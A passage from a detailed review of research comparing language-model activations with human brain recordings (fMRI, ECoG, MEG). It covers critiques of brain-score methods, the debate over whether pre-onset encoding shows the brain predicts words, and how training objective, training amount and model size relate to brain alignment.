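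A weak relationship could still exist, because with 34 models a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant in the one-sided test that Hadidi and colleagues used. The perplexities, which they took from the original paper, also imperfectly measure how well a model predicts text, since they come from a linear map added to a frozen model.

The consistency between datasets also mostly disappeared. All nine correlations between datasets were significant with shuffled splits, but only one was significant without the static embeddings. The consistency that Schrimpf and colleagues had read as a sign of generality therefore probably came from an artefact shared by the three datasets. Models that represented neighbouring samples as similar would have done well on all of them.

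Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that GPT-2 models outperformed bidirectional transformers and recurrent networks. This advantage depended partly on pooling, the step that combines a model's token vectors into one vector per brain sample. The passage data contain one fMRI response per sentence, so Schrimpf and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector of its last token, which in these data is always a full stop.

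Last-token pooling put bidirectional models at a disadvantage, possibly because the last token, a full stop, has no special role in them. Every token in a bidirectional model can draw on the whole sentence, whereas only the last token can in a unidirectional model, so that token's vector is a reasonable summary. With last-token pooling, 51.1% of comparisons between a unidirectional and a bidirectional transformer on the passage data significantly favoured the unidirectional one, even with contiguous splits. Fewer than 10% did when Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the token vectors, or used the best method for each model.

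Unidirectional transformers also didn't consistently outperform recent recurrent networks from the RWKV family. A high brain score on these data therefore doesn't require a transformer, which weakens the idea that transformers are uniquely brain-like.

### Position, word rate and static embeddings

Contextual models did still have higher brain scores than static embeddings in all three datasets, as in the original results. This could mean that models and brains both combine words into larger meanings. But a contextual model's activations, unlike static embeddings, can also carry information about the position of a word or sentence in a text.

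To test this, Hadidi and colleagues built another baseline from position and word rate:

- **Passages:** the position of the sentence in its passage, from first to fourth, and the number of words in it.
- **Sentences:** the position of the word, from first to eighth.
- **Stories:** a signal that rises at the start of the story and then stays flat, and the number of words in each two-second scan.

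This baseline matched static embeddings on the passages, rivalled contextual models on the sentences and outperformed them on the stories.

Two models can have equal brain scores but explain different parts of the activity. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the variance that GPT-2 XL explains is also explained by the simple features:

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT-2

R² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If GPT-2 XL explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5%, and the two together explain 3.1%, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.6 percentage points to the simple features. That is a fifth of the 3.0% it explains alone, so Ω is 80%.

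For the passages, position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. For the sentences, position accounted for over 80%. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. RoBERTa-Large, Llama and RWKV gave similar results.

For the stories, position and word rate accounted for nearly 100%, but this figure means little because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance there, and Ω is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Feghhi and colleagues had found that GPT-2 XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions in the story data better than chance.

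Feghhi and colleagues also report absolute values for the passages, which come from two experiments. The table shows the average percentage of a voxel's variance that each feature set explained. Rows with several kinds of feature use the best-performing combination that includes the last one named.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
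| Plus static embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| Plus word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| Plus sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Simpler features and GPT-2 XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the second experiment, position, length and static embeddings did better than GPT-2 XL. In the first, GPT-2 XL explained about a quarter more variance than they did, and adding features for word senses and sentence structure closed less than a third of the gap. The simpler features therefore miss some of what GPT-2 XL shares with the brain, but this amounts to about half a percent of a voxel's variance.

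A high Ω doesn't prove that the match is trivial, because position may carry linguistic content. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, which was interpreted in the study that first reported these recordings as the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that only counts words would also follow this rise. Some of the passages present information in a consistent order, so a sentence's position may also predict what kind of thing it describes. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these responses reflect position, language or both.

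The case for an artefact is stronger for the stories, where the signal changes mainly at the beginning. Antonello and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in the first 100 seconds of other stories and removed those samples from their test data.

### Why untrained transformers scored well

Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these two predictors did not significantly improve the fit in any voxel, electrode or region.

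Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can contain this information. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token to mark its position. Before training, these vectors are random but the same for every text, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar representations when researchers sum over their tokens.

Summed token vectors reflect sentence length because of GELU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part of each layer. GELU shrinks negative inputs much more than positive ones. For example, inputs of 1 and −1 average zero, but their outputs are about 0.84 and −0.16, which average 0.34. Every token's vector therefore contains a similar constant component, so when researchers sum the vectors over a sentence, this component grows with the number of tokens.

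In one of the passage experiments, six of ten random versions of GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best from layer 0, the input to the network. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so these scores can't come from the way a transformer combines words. The random embedding in the original study may have done so badly because it had no information about context or position.

Schrimpf and Tuckute, who both worked on the original study, returned to the question with AlKhamissi and other colleagues in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). The paper cites the 2024 critique and splits the passages more strictly, holding out whole topics. Hadidi and colleagues had held out whole passages but kept others on the same topic in the training set. Holding out topics halved the raw brain scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more, but untrained models still scored about 50% as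 high as trained ones.

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to how the networks combine information across tokens. Untrained networks that did so scored higher than those that used only the last token, even when they simply averaged the token vectors. In a transformer, attention with positional encoding gave the highest score.

These results are compatible with the reanalysis. Position and length carry over to new topics because they do not depend on what a passage is about. The benefit of positional encoding is also expected if position drives the score.

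A control with random text is harder to reconcile with that explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave trained models random token sequences of the same length as the originals, which also preserved position. Untrained models given the real text still had higher brain scores. However, random tokens could make a trained model's activations erratic and so obscure the position signal. Adding position and length to the regression on all five of their datasets would be a more direct test.

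### How far the correction reaches

Hadidi and colleagues say explicitly that their conclusions apply only to the three datasets, not to the field as a whole. They note that studies with larger samples and longer, more natural stories often find higher brain scores in models that predict the next word better.

Their own data may also put language models at a disadvantage. When samples are few and noisy, a regression can estimate weights for a handful of position features much more reliably than for GPT-2 XL's 1,600 activations. Ridge regression reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the activations may contain more information about these brain responses than the scores show.

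Nastase, who reviewed a preprint of the reanalysis in *Open reviews*, calls its central criticism "unequivocally correct" but worries that readers will dismiss encoding models altogether because of it. He suspects that the choice of voxels favoured the simple baselines. The localizer selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but a brain score depends on how responses differ between sentences, and a voxel that responds strongly to every sentence leaves a language model little variation to predict.

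The published paper accepts this as a limitation, though it cites evidence that responses in these areas vary reliably between sentences. It also no longer scales the features using the test data or sets negative results to zero voxel by voxel, two practices that Nastase had criticised in the preprint.

Most studies don't use shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues found eight that do, only one of which clearly said so. Seven of the eight used the recordings from the 2021 paper. The other is Mischler and colleagues' study of layer order, where Nastase expects the problem to be less serious because the recordings are ECoG. Goldstein and colleagues' ECoG timing study and Caucheteux and colleagues' study of 305 listeners both used contiguous splits.

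The near-100% scores also depend on the dataset. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on five datasets, including the original three. At the end of training, it reached 105% of the noise ceiling on the passages and 82% on the ECoG sentences, but 63% on a set of 1,000 six-word sentences, 13% on the original stories and 5% on two other stories. A score can exceed 100% because the ceiling is based on how well other people's recordings predict one person's, and a model can sometimes predict them better.

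*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and fMRI responses persist after dimensionality reduction, so they don't simply result from models having so many activations. It also finds these correlations only in models trained on human language. Networks trained on other sequences can represent position and length too, so the second finding is evidence that, at least in some recordings, the match involves more than those two features.

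## Whether the brain encodes a word before it is heard

Language models learn by predicting the next token. If the brain also predicts the next word while a person listens, the two systems share part of their objective, and similar internal organisation would be less surprising; otherwise, any resemblance must have another cause. Brain scores for words a person has already heard can't show whether the brain predicts, because they show what information the brain contains, not how it got there. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a word in brain activity before the person hears it.

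People can predict many words when someone asks them to. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast story. On average they were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". People guessed a word correctly more often when GPT-2 gave it a higher probability, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.79). But people may not be guessing words when they are just following a story.

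### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein and colleagues had nine epilepsy patients simply listen to the story. They ran the same lag-by-lag ECoG analysis as in their study of layer timing, but with static embeddings instead of GPT-2's layers, and averaged the results over the 160 left-hemisphere electrodes that responded reliably to words. The brain score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before onset, which is called pre-onset encoding.

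Two further results looked like prediction:

- Pre-onset encoding was stronger for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly than for words it had failed to predict.
- When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, activity before onset matched the word it had predicted, and activity after onset matched the word the patients heard. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 predicts "ocean", but the next word is "rainforest".

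Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continuously predicts the next word. Their study avoided the problem of shuffled splits by holding out contiguous stretches of the story, as Nastase, who worked on it, notes in *Open reviews*.

### Forecasts several words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, argued that the brain also predicts further ahead. Using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories, they predicted brain activity for each word from GPT-2's activations for that word. They then added the model's activations for seven later words and measured how much the predictions improved.

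The improvement was largest, at 23%, when the added words were those two to eight places ahead, or about three seconds of speech. The best distance was slightly longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, and it was longer for meaning (eight words) than for syntax (five). If the brain does make such forecasts, next-word prediction is only part of its objective, and the overlap with language models is smaller than the ECoG study suggests.

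But the added words may have helped by describing what the story had been about so far. Caucheteux and colleagues got a similar, though smaller, improvement when they replaced the real future words with a continuation that GPT-2 wrote from the preceding text alone. The timing is also coarse, since a single scan covers about four words at the stories' average speed.

### How a later word reveals an earlier one

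Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed that a regression can produce pre-onset encoding even if the brain predicts nothing. Neighbouring words depend on each other, as in "Sherlock Holmes", and the dependence works in both directions. By Bayes' rule:

p(earlier | later) / p(earlier) = p(later | earlier) / p(later)

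Suppose that one word in 2,000 in a set of detective stories is "Sherlock", one in 1,000 is "Holmes", and "Holmes" follows 90% of the uses of "Sherlock". "Holmes" is then 900 times as likely after "Sherlock" as on average (0.9 ÷ 0.001). By the rule, "Sherlock" must also be 900 times as likely before "Holmes" as on average, which gives it a probability of 45% (900 ÷ 2,000). Anyone who knows that the current word is "Holmes" can therefore make a good guess at the previous one.

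Just before "Holmes" begins, the listener's brain is still responding to "Sherlock". With enough examples, a regression can learn to turn the vector for "Holmes" into a typical response to "Sherlock". It then gets a positive brain score for the moment before "Holmes", even if the listener isn't expecting the word.

The rule also helps explain why the effect is stronger for predictable words. The more the preceding words raise the probability of a word, the more information that word contains about them. The same explanation could also apply to GPT-2's wrong predictions. GPT-2 predicts "ocean" from "our story begins deep in the", so the vector for "ocean" contains information about the words the patients had just heard.

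Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this the "mirage" pathway and contrasts it with a "predictive coding" pathway, in which the brain itself computes the next word. Both pathways lead to pre-onset encoding.

### Systems that cannot predict

Schönmann and colleagues first looked in MEG recordings for the two effects, pre-onset encoding and its increase for predictable words. In their main recordings, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, about 86,000 words. They found both effects in all three people. The advantage for predictable words was 17%, 25% and 46%, measured over a different stretch of time in each person. Pre-onset encoding appeared even when they represented each word by a random vector, which identifies the word but contains no information about its meaning.

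They then repeated the analysis on two passive control systems, which contain the stimulus but cannot predict what comes next. In one, they replaced the brain activity at each moment with the static embedding of the word being spoken. In the other, they replaced it with the sound's overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. The table shows where each effect appeared.

| Signal | Pre-onset encoding | Stronger for predictable words |
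|---|---|---|
| MEG, natural audiobooks | Yes | Yes |
| MEG, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Static word embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the audiobooks | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the 2022 podcast | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the computer-generated speech | Yes | No |

A sound recording can't predict anything, so neither effect is enough to demonstrate prediction. When 27 other people heard computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound and unreliable in the listeners' brain data. Schönmann and colleagues take this parallel as a sign that the brain results follow the structure of the stimulus. However, there was less than a tenth as much data per person, which could have hidden a real effect.

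Schönmann and colleagues analysed the words and sound of the 2022 podcast, but not the patients' ECoG recordings. They showed that both effects can arise from this story without prediction, but they didn't measure how much of the ECoG result arises this way. Prediction could still contribute to it.

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether prediction is simply picking up on dependencies between words. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram contains the same dependencies but doesn't predict anything. A brain that predicts would use these dependencies, but the researchers' regression uses them too, so we can't tell from a good brain score whether the brain or the regression is doing the predicting.

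### Why the corrections fall short

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and tried to remove the dependencies in several ways.

**Removing repeated word pairs.** With random vectors, the regression can link "Holmes" to "Sherlock" only if the pair appears in its training data. Goldstein and colleagues therefore removed word pairs that occurred more than once, and pre-onset encoding survived. But when Schönmann and colleagues did the same, the random vectors still predicted the sound before each word, in both the podcast and their own two datasets. This can happen because different pairs can follow the same pattern. If the training data contain "the dog" and the test data contain "a dog", the regression can still learn that a short, unstressed word tends to come before "dog".

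**Residualising the embeddings** means subtracting from each word's vector whatever can be predicted from the previous word's vector. In "You know my methods", researchers use linear regression to predict the vector for "know" from the vector for "You" and keep only the remainder, then do the same for "my" and "methods". Goldstein and colleagues used a simpler version.

Schönmann and colleagues found that after residualising, the embeddings no longer predicted earlier word vectors. The residuals still predicted the earlier sound, however, and in natural speech they still did so better for predictable words. Residualising removes only the part of a word's vector that is a linear function of the previous word's vector, and the sound of a word isn't such a function. What remains of the vector for "methods" still identifies the word, so the regression can still learn what people tend to hear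 before it.

Goldstein and colleagues also found that the previous and upcoming words together predicted brain activity before the upcoming word began better than the previous word alone. Schönmann and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind have the same weakness, because the upcoming word can improve the prediction by adding information about what the listener has already heard.

They argue that no adjustment to the embeddings can solve the problem, because the dependencies are also present in the brain signal. They propose counting pre-onset encoding as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a passive system such as the sound. Their MEG results didn't meet this standard.

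Even a brain that predicts could fail this test, though, because noise lowers brain scores but researchers can measure the sound almost perfectly. Failing it in MEG is therefore only weak evidence that the brain doesn't predict. Schönmann and colleagues suggest trying the test with cleaner recordings such as ECoG.

### Do expected and heard words share a neural code?

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) also reject pre-onset encoding as evidence that the brain activates words in advance, but for a different reason. They analysed the same audiobook recordings, along with the ECoG recordings from the 2022 study. Szewczyk worked on both critiques.

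They disagree with Schönmann and colleagues about what causes pre-onset encoding. They removed the influence of the previous eight words, about two seconds of speech, from each embedding, and pre-onset encoding was almost unchanged. Removing repeated word pairs reduced it only slightly. They concluded that similarity between neighbouring embeddings can't explain pre-onset encoding.

That conclusion is correct but limited. It doesn't contradict the results with sound, where the dependencies also survived correction of the embeddings. In their response to the reviews of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, the researchers accept that remaining dependencies between words might explain the pre-onset encoding they still found. The two groups now seem to disagree much less than they do in their papers.

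Azizpour and colleagues' own argument rests on a test called temporal generalisation:

1. They fit the regression to brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a word begins, when the brain score is highest.
2. They use the same weights to predict activity at other times, including before the word.
3. If the brain activates the word early, in the form it takes once the person hears it, the weights should also work before onset.

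The weights worked only in a narrow window just before the word, so they could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the pre-onset encoding. The researchers then removed from the earlier activity whatever it shared with the later activity. This eliminated the small overlap but left most of the pre-onset encoding.

One reviewer objected that an expected word need not have the same neural code as a heard one. The brain might represent several likely words at once, or only some features of their meaning. The code for a heard word also keeps changing. The Transmitter's *Shifting neural code powers speech comprehension* describes two studies from 2025 in which the brain moved information about speech through a series of different patterns, which may stop successive sounds from interfering. If a word's code at 300 milliseconds is different a little later, there is little reason to expect that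 same code before the word is heard. Azizpour and colleagues now agree that their test rules out only early activation of the same code.

They put more weight on another analysis, modelled on the fMRI study by Caucheteux and colleagues. If the brain represents the next word in any form that a linear regression can detect, adding that word's vector should improve predictions of brain activity before the word begins. In both MEG and ECoG, the improvement came only about 250 milliseconds after the start of the current word. The next word began 230 to 240 milliseconds after the current one on average, so listeners were already hearing it. The result was the same with static embeddings, which contain no forecast of what comes next.

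This conflicts with the 2022 finding, from the same ECoG recordings, that the upcoming word did improve predictions before onset. The choice of vectors may explain the conflict. Goldstein and colleagues used random vectors for the 2022 comparison, and these carry no information about what kind of word they stand for. The upcoming word could therefore have improved predictions by indicating whether the previous word was, say, an article or a verb. Static embeddings and GPT-2's activations already contain that information.

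Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the slow blood responses measured by fMRI may reflect broad expectations about the story's content, which wouldn't show up as predictions of particular words. This is possible, but nobody seems to have checked the fMRI analysis against a passive control. Later words also indicate the topic of the current ones, so including them could improve a brain score even if the brain predicts nothing.

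Both critiques appeared in the journal eLife, whose editors called the evidence from Schönmann and colleagues "convincing" and that from Azizpour and colleagues "incomplete". The editors wanted more detail about the analyses and more attention to the possibility of separate codes. One reviewer also asked for significance tests, which the researchers have promised to add.

### Listeners and speakers

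*Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations* (Goldstein, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply from Goldstein's group. They used ECoG to record four epilepsy patients during about 100 hours of ordinary conversation in hospital, half listening and half speaking. They used static embeddings and compared the words to which a language model assigned the highest and lowest probabilities.

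When patients listened, pre-onset encoding was again stronger for probable words, mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus. When they spoke, it was stronger for improbable words at 110 of 123 electrodes and for probable words at four. Both patterns remained when the researchers used only words that were probable in some contexts and improbable in others.

If dependencies between words were the only source of pre-onset encoding, the pattern should be the same in speaking and listening. The reversal shows that something else contributes when people speak. But speakers choose their words before saying them, so their brains should contain information about the next word whether or not listeners predict anything. The result for listeners still needs its own passive control, which the study doesn't include. Using the same words in both groups doesn't help, because a word carries more information about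 its context when that context makes the word likely.

The study also found that speakers paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before improbable words, including when the researchers compared the same words in different contexts. This strengthens the objection, because it means the sound before a word differs according to how predictable the word is. A listener's brain that only followed the sound would therefore also respond differently before probable and improbable words.

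### Responses to unexpected words

The evidence for prediction that these critiques do not undermine comes mostly from responses measured after a word begins. It relies on surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which is also a language model's loss at that word. Many studies have found that people read high-surprisal words more slowly and have stronger brain responses to them. In the 2022 recordings, the relationship between surprisal and brain activity peaked about 400 milliseconds after the word began. Schönmann and colleagues stress that they aren't questioning this work or the idea that people predict language.

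These responses show that the brain is sensitive to how probable a word is in context, and that language models estimate this probability well. Some of the effect can come from other properties of speech. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) notes that faster stretches of speech tend to contain less predictable words, so its authors removed the effect of word rate from surprisal before relating it to fMRI signals.

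Even a clean surprisal effect doesn't show that the listener expected a particular word before hearing it. In "She posted the letter in the piano", the last word could cause a strong response because the brain had prepared for "box", or because "piano" is hard to fit into the sentence once it is heard. Surprisal was first proposed as a measure of how hard a word is to fit into the syntax of a sentence.

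In a recent study, Patrick Krauss, Achim Schilling and colleagues used MEG and scalp electrodes to record brain activity in people listening to an audiobook. According to Neuroscience News, they found activity before words began and stronger responses to unexpected words, and Krauss said that this proved "that the brain actively predicts language". The early activity could have the same causes as pre-onset encoding, and the stronger responses could come from difficulty fitting the word into the sentence. Schilling is more cautious, saying in a Bernstein Network release that similar results don't automatically mean the brain and language models work in the same way.

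Controlled experiments can separate expectation from the effects of neighbouring words more easily than recordings of natural stories can. Azizpour and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which scalp recordings made just before a highly predictable noun showed whether it referred to something animate. However, the noun followed a one-second gap, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they don't during normal speech. Similar doubts exist outside language. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* reanalysed MEG recordings of people hearing regular and random sequences of tones, and did not support an earlier study's conclusion that the brain activates an expected tone before it sounds.

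Better experiments might establish that listeners predict words, but this would not show that brains and language models share a training objective. A language model's prediction errors change its weights during training, and Antonello describes predictive coding as a similar theory of how the brain *learns*. But an adult could predict words using knowledge acquired in some other way, for instance by working out what people mean. None of these studies tests whether people learn language from their errors in predicting words. Models and brains could also match without a shared objective if predicting text happens to produce features that are useful for many purposes.

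## Training objective, training time and model size

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth accept that networks that predict text well tend to have high brain scores. But they think predicting text is only one of several ways to discover useful features of language, such as parts of speech, topics, and what a pronoun refers to. If they are right, other tasks that require these features should also produce networks that fit the brain.

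### A correlation with German translation

Antonello and Huth compared 97 ways of representing the same text as vectors. These came from static word embeddings, unidirectional models such as GPT-2, masked models such as BERT (which learn to fill in hidden words), networks that label parts of speech or names, and networks that translate English into German or Mandarin. They calculated a brain score for each, using fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories.

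Representations that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.85), much as Schrimpf and colleagues had found. The researchers then measured how general each representation was:

1. They trained a small linear network to compress word embeddings of the text into 20 numbers, keeping what it needed to reconstruct the representation.
2. They used those 20 numbers to predict each of the other 96 representations.
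3. For each target, they compared the sources in pairs. If source A had a smaller error than source B on 75% of the test samples, A's ratio against B was 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.
4. They averaged these ratios over all targets and opponents.

Every source is limited to 20 numbers, so a representation can't score higher just because it is large. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.86, which is not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

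Finally, they measured how well each representation transferred to a single target, taken from the English-to-German network. This also correlated with brain scores (r = 0.78). None of the participants spoke fluent German, so the correlation can't mean that their brains were translating into German. A representation that contains a lot of information about language does well on all these measures, so a correlation with any one of them doesn't show what the brain's objective is.

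Antonello and Huth stress that this isn't evidence against predictive coding. It also doesn't prove that generality causes high brain scores, because the measures are too closely related to separate. The 97 representations come from about 14 models. Many are layers of the same network, so there are far fewer than 97 independent cases.

### The best layers for prediction

Their second argument compares layers within GPT-2. The last layers are best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the model and then fell sharply. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, adding layer 12 to a regression that already contained layer 9 explained no significant extra variance. If part of the brain held a prediction in a form similar to GPT-2's, layer 12 should have explained extra variance there.

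Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended this comparison to six language models from the OPT and Pythia families. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors and how well the layer could predict the next token. The table shows how each measure correlated with brain scores across layers.

| Measure | fMRI | ECoG |
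|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next token | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.83 |

If prediction explained the differences between layers, the first row would be close to −1. Intrinsic dimension was highest around the layers where meaning was easiest to decode. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the brain resembles a model's rich description of the text, not the prediction the model derives from it. But high dimension alone doesn't produce a high brain score. Random features with an even higher dimension scored only about 0.04, compared with over 0.1 for the best layers of trained models. Yang and colleagues did not find that dimensionality followed brain scores across layers, so the relationship may not hold for every model and dataset.

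These comparisons are good evidence that the recorded brain activity does not resemble a model's final prediction. They are much weaker evidence about the training objective, because next-token prediction shaped the middle layers as well as the last one. A brain that learned by predicting could also have its richest features at an intermediate stage. Antonello and Huth reply that anyone who defends this looser form of predictive coding needs to say what evidence would count against it.

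### Holding prediction constant

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, asked whether any of the match between language models and brains remains after accounting for next-word prediction. They compared three small GPT-2 models with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They fine-tuned each model on part of the chapter, which improved both its predictions and its brain scores on the rest. They also scrambled the word order in each 20-word input, which keeps the words but disrupts their combined meaning.

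Scrambling makes a model worse at predicting the next word. The researchers chose a fine-tuned version for which this loss was about the same as for the original model, then compared the losses in brain score:

residual = (tuned − tuned scrambled) − (original − original scrambled)

Suppose scrambling lowers the original model's brain score from 0.10 to 0.08 and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.08. The tuned model's score falls by 0.04 and the original's by 0.02, so the residual is 0.02. Both models lost the same amount of next-word prediction ability, so something else must explain the residual, such as information about how words combine.

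The residual was positive in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus for all three models. This suggests that next-word prediction doesn't fully explain the match, and it is compatible with Antonello and Huth's account. But the statistical evidence is weak, since the eight participants varied a lot. The subtraction also assumes that brain scores rise linearly with predictive ability, but their correlation in these data was only 0.61. Merlin and Toneva add that their method can't assess the training objective, because all their models learned by predicting the next word.

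### Other training objectives

Networks trained on other tasks provide a more direct test. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) trained GloVe, an LSTM (a recurrent network), GPT-2 and BERT on the same text with the same vocabulary. They compared the models using fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, and tested each model on whole held-out recording runs.

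Training raised the brain score by an average of 0.045 for GPT-2 and 0.044 for BERT. Of the 10% of voxels that improved most for each model, 85% were the same. Masked prediction therefore seems to produce about as much brain-relevant information as next-token prediction.

BERT outperformed GPT-2 throughout the language network. Its training objective may not be the reason, because BERT's vector for a word also contains information about the words that follow, and each two-second scan covers several words. The models were also small, with at most four layers.

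Better text prediction didn't reliably come with a higher brain score. The LSTMs were worse than GPT-2 at predicting text but had higher brain scores on average. Within each type of model, adding layers improved both measures, but further training sometimes improved one without the other.

Cheng and colleagues also included speech models with other objectives. WavLM learns to fill in hidden stretches of speech and remove noise, and Whisper learns to transcribe speech. The best speech layers also had brain scores above 0.1. However, filling in hidden speech is a kind of prediction, and networks for transcription and translation usually produce their output one token at a time. The evidence shows that predicting the next word of the *same* text isn't necessary, but some kind of prediction may still be.

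Brain scores can also rise when a language model learns a new task. Merlin and Toneva cite Aw and Toneva's finding that training models to summarise stories raised their brain scores without improving next-word prediction. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* cites similar evidence for instruction tuning. In both cases the models had already learned most of their features by predicting text, so these results only show that brain scores can improve without better prediction.

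Researchers have begun to manipulate the objective and the brain score separately. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes two-layer GPT-2 networks that learn to predict the next token, to judge whether a sequence is grammatical, or to do both. Comparing them isolates the objective well, but the vocabulary has only 79 tokens, far fewer than ordinary text requires. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) aims to fine-tune models so that their brain scores fall while their language modelling stays about as good. Such a model would show that predicting text well doesn't require a high brain score.

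### Brain scores over the course of training

If next-token prediction steadily made models more brain-like, brain scores should keep rising throughout training. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this in *From Language to Cognition* with eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They analysed 34 saved versions of each model, from before training to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens, using five sets of recordings from the brain's language network.

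Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens. They then rose sharply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. Roughly the last 97% of training brought no further improvement. For the passages, the researchers also tested an early visual area. Scores there stayed flat throughout, so training doesn't make a model better at predicting every brain signal.

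The plateau also appeared in SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, its average brain score rose from 50% to 54% of the noise ceiling. Its accuracy stayed at about 80% on grammar tests and rose from 52% to 57% on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In the Pythia models, brain scores also correlated more strongly with performance on two grammar benchmarks than on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.002). AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the human language network mainly encodes linguistic structure, while reasoning depends on other parts of the brain. This agrees with the evidence from people with aphasia, but the correlation is weak support because brain scores and grammar scores both rise early and then flatten. Anything else a model learns in the same period would correlate with brain scores just as well.

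*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* identifies word meaning, rather than grammar, as the main source of the match between language models and the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues' study can show only a limited amount about reasoning because, as they point out, the texts used in the available recordings don't reliably engage the multiple demand or theory of mind networks. Models could therefore have become more similar to those networks later in training without anyone detecting it.

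Up to about 2 billion training tokens, models with lower next-word prediction loss had higher brain scores. After that, this relationship faded, as did the one between brain scores and how well the models' surprisal matched human reading times. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the models had become better than people at predicting text and were learning regularities that people don't use. They take the comparison with human ability from other research, so they haven't shown that these models surpassed people at the point when the relationships faded.

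The correlation between loss and brain scores also weakens for a simpler statistical reason, which is that brain scores vary little once they level off. On either explanation, the results don't support the idea that a network keeps becoming more brain-like as it is further optimised for next-token prediction. They are still compatible with brains and language models sharing an objective if the match is closest when a model predicts about as well as a person does.

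### A child's amount of text

One objection to using language models as models of the brain is that they need far more text than people do. A child hears an estimated 30 to 110 million words by age 10. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The 100-million-word model had about the same brain score as the standard GPT-2 (p = 0.99), which learned from far more text. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words scored significantly lower.

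Hosseini and colleagues tested the models on the reading passages from the 2021 study and followed its procedure of dividing the sentences into five batches. They don't mention keeping sentences from the same passage together. If neighbouring sentences ended up in different batches, part of the score could come from the autocorrelation that Hadidi and colleagues identified. The early plateau would then partly reflect how soon a model learns to represent sentences from the same passage as similar.

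AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics and also found an early plateau, so the general conclusion probably holds. The figure of 100 million words is less certain. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models had barely improved after 128 million tokens, perhaps because their weights had been updated only about 60 times by then. Hosseini and colleagues' model was trained on the same 100 million words many times, for a total of about 1.9 billion tokens. In their second experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on only 105 million tokens, without repetition, scored significantly lower than the fully trained one.

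The amount of language a child encounters may therefore contain enough information, but a transformer seems to need more than a dozen training passes over it. The amount needed also depends on the training objective. BERT-like models trained on 100 million words still had lower brain scores than a fully trained version.

### Why more features can raise a brain score

Larger models predict text better, and several studies have found that they also have higher brain scores. Cheng and colleagues cite 2023 work by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth in which brain scores grew with the size of both language and speech models. But larger models usually have longer vectors too, which gives the regression more features.

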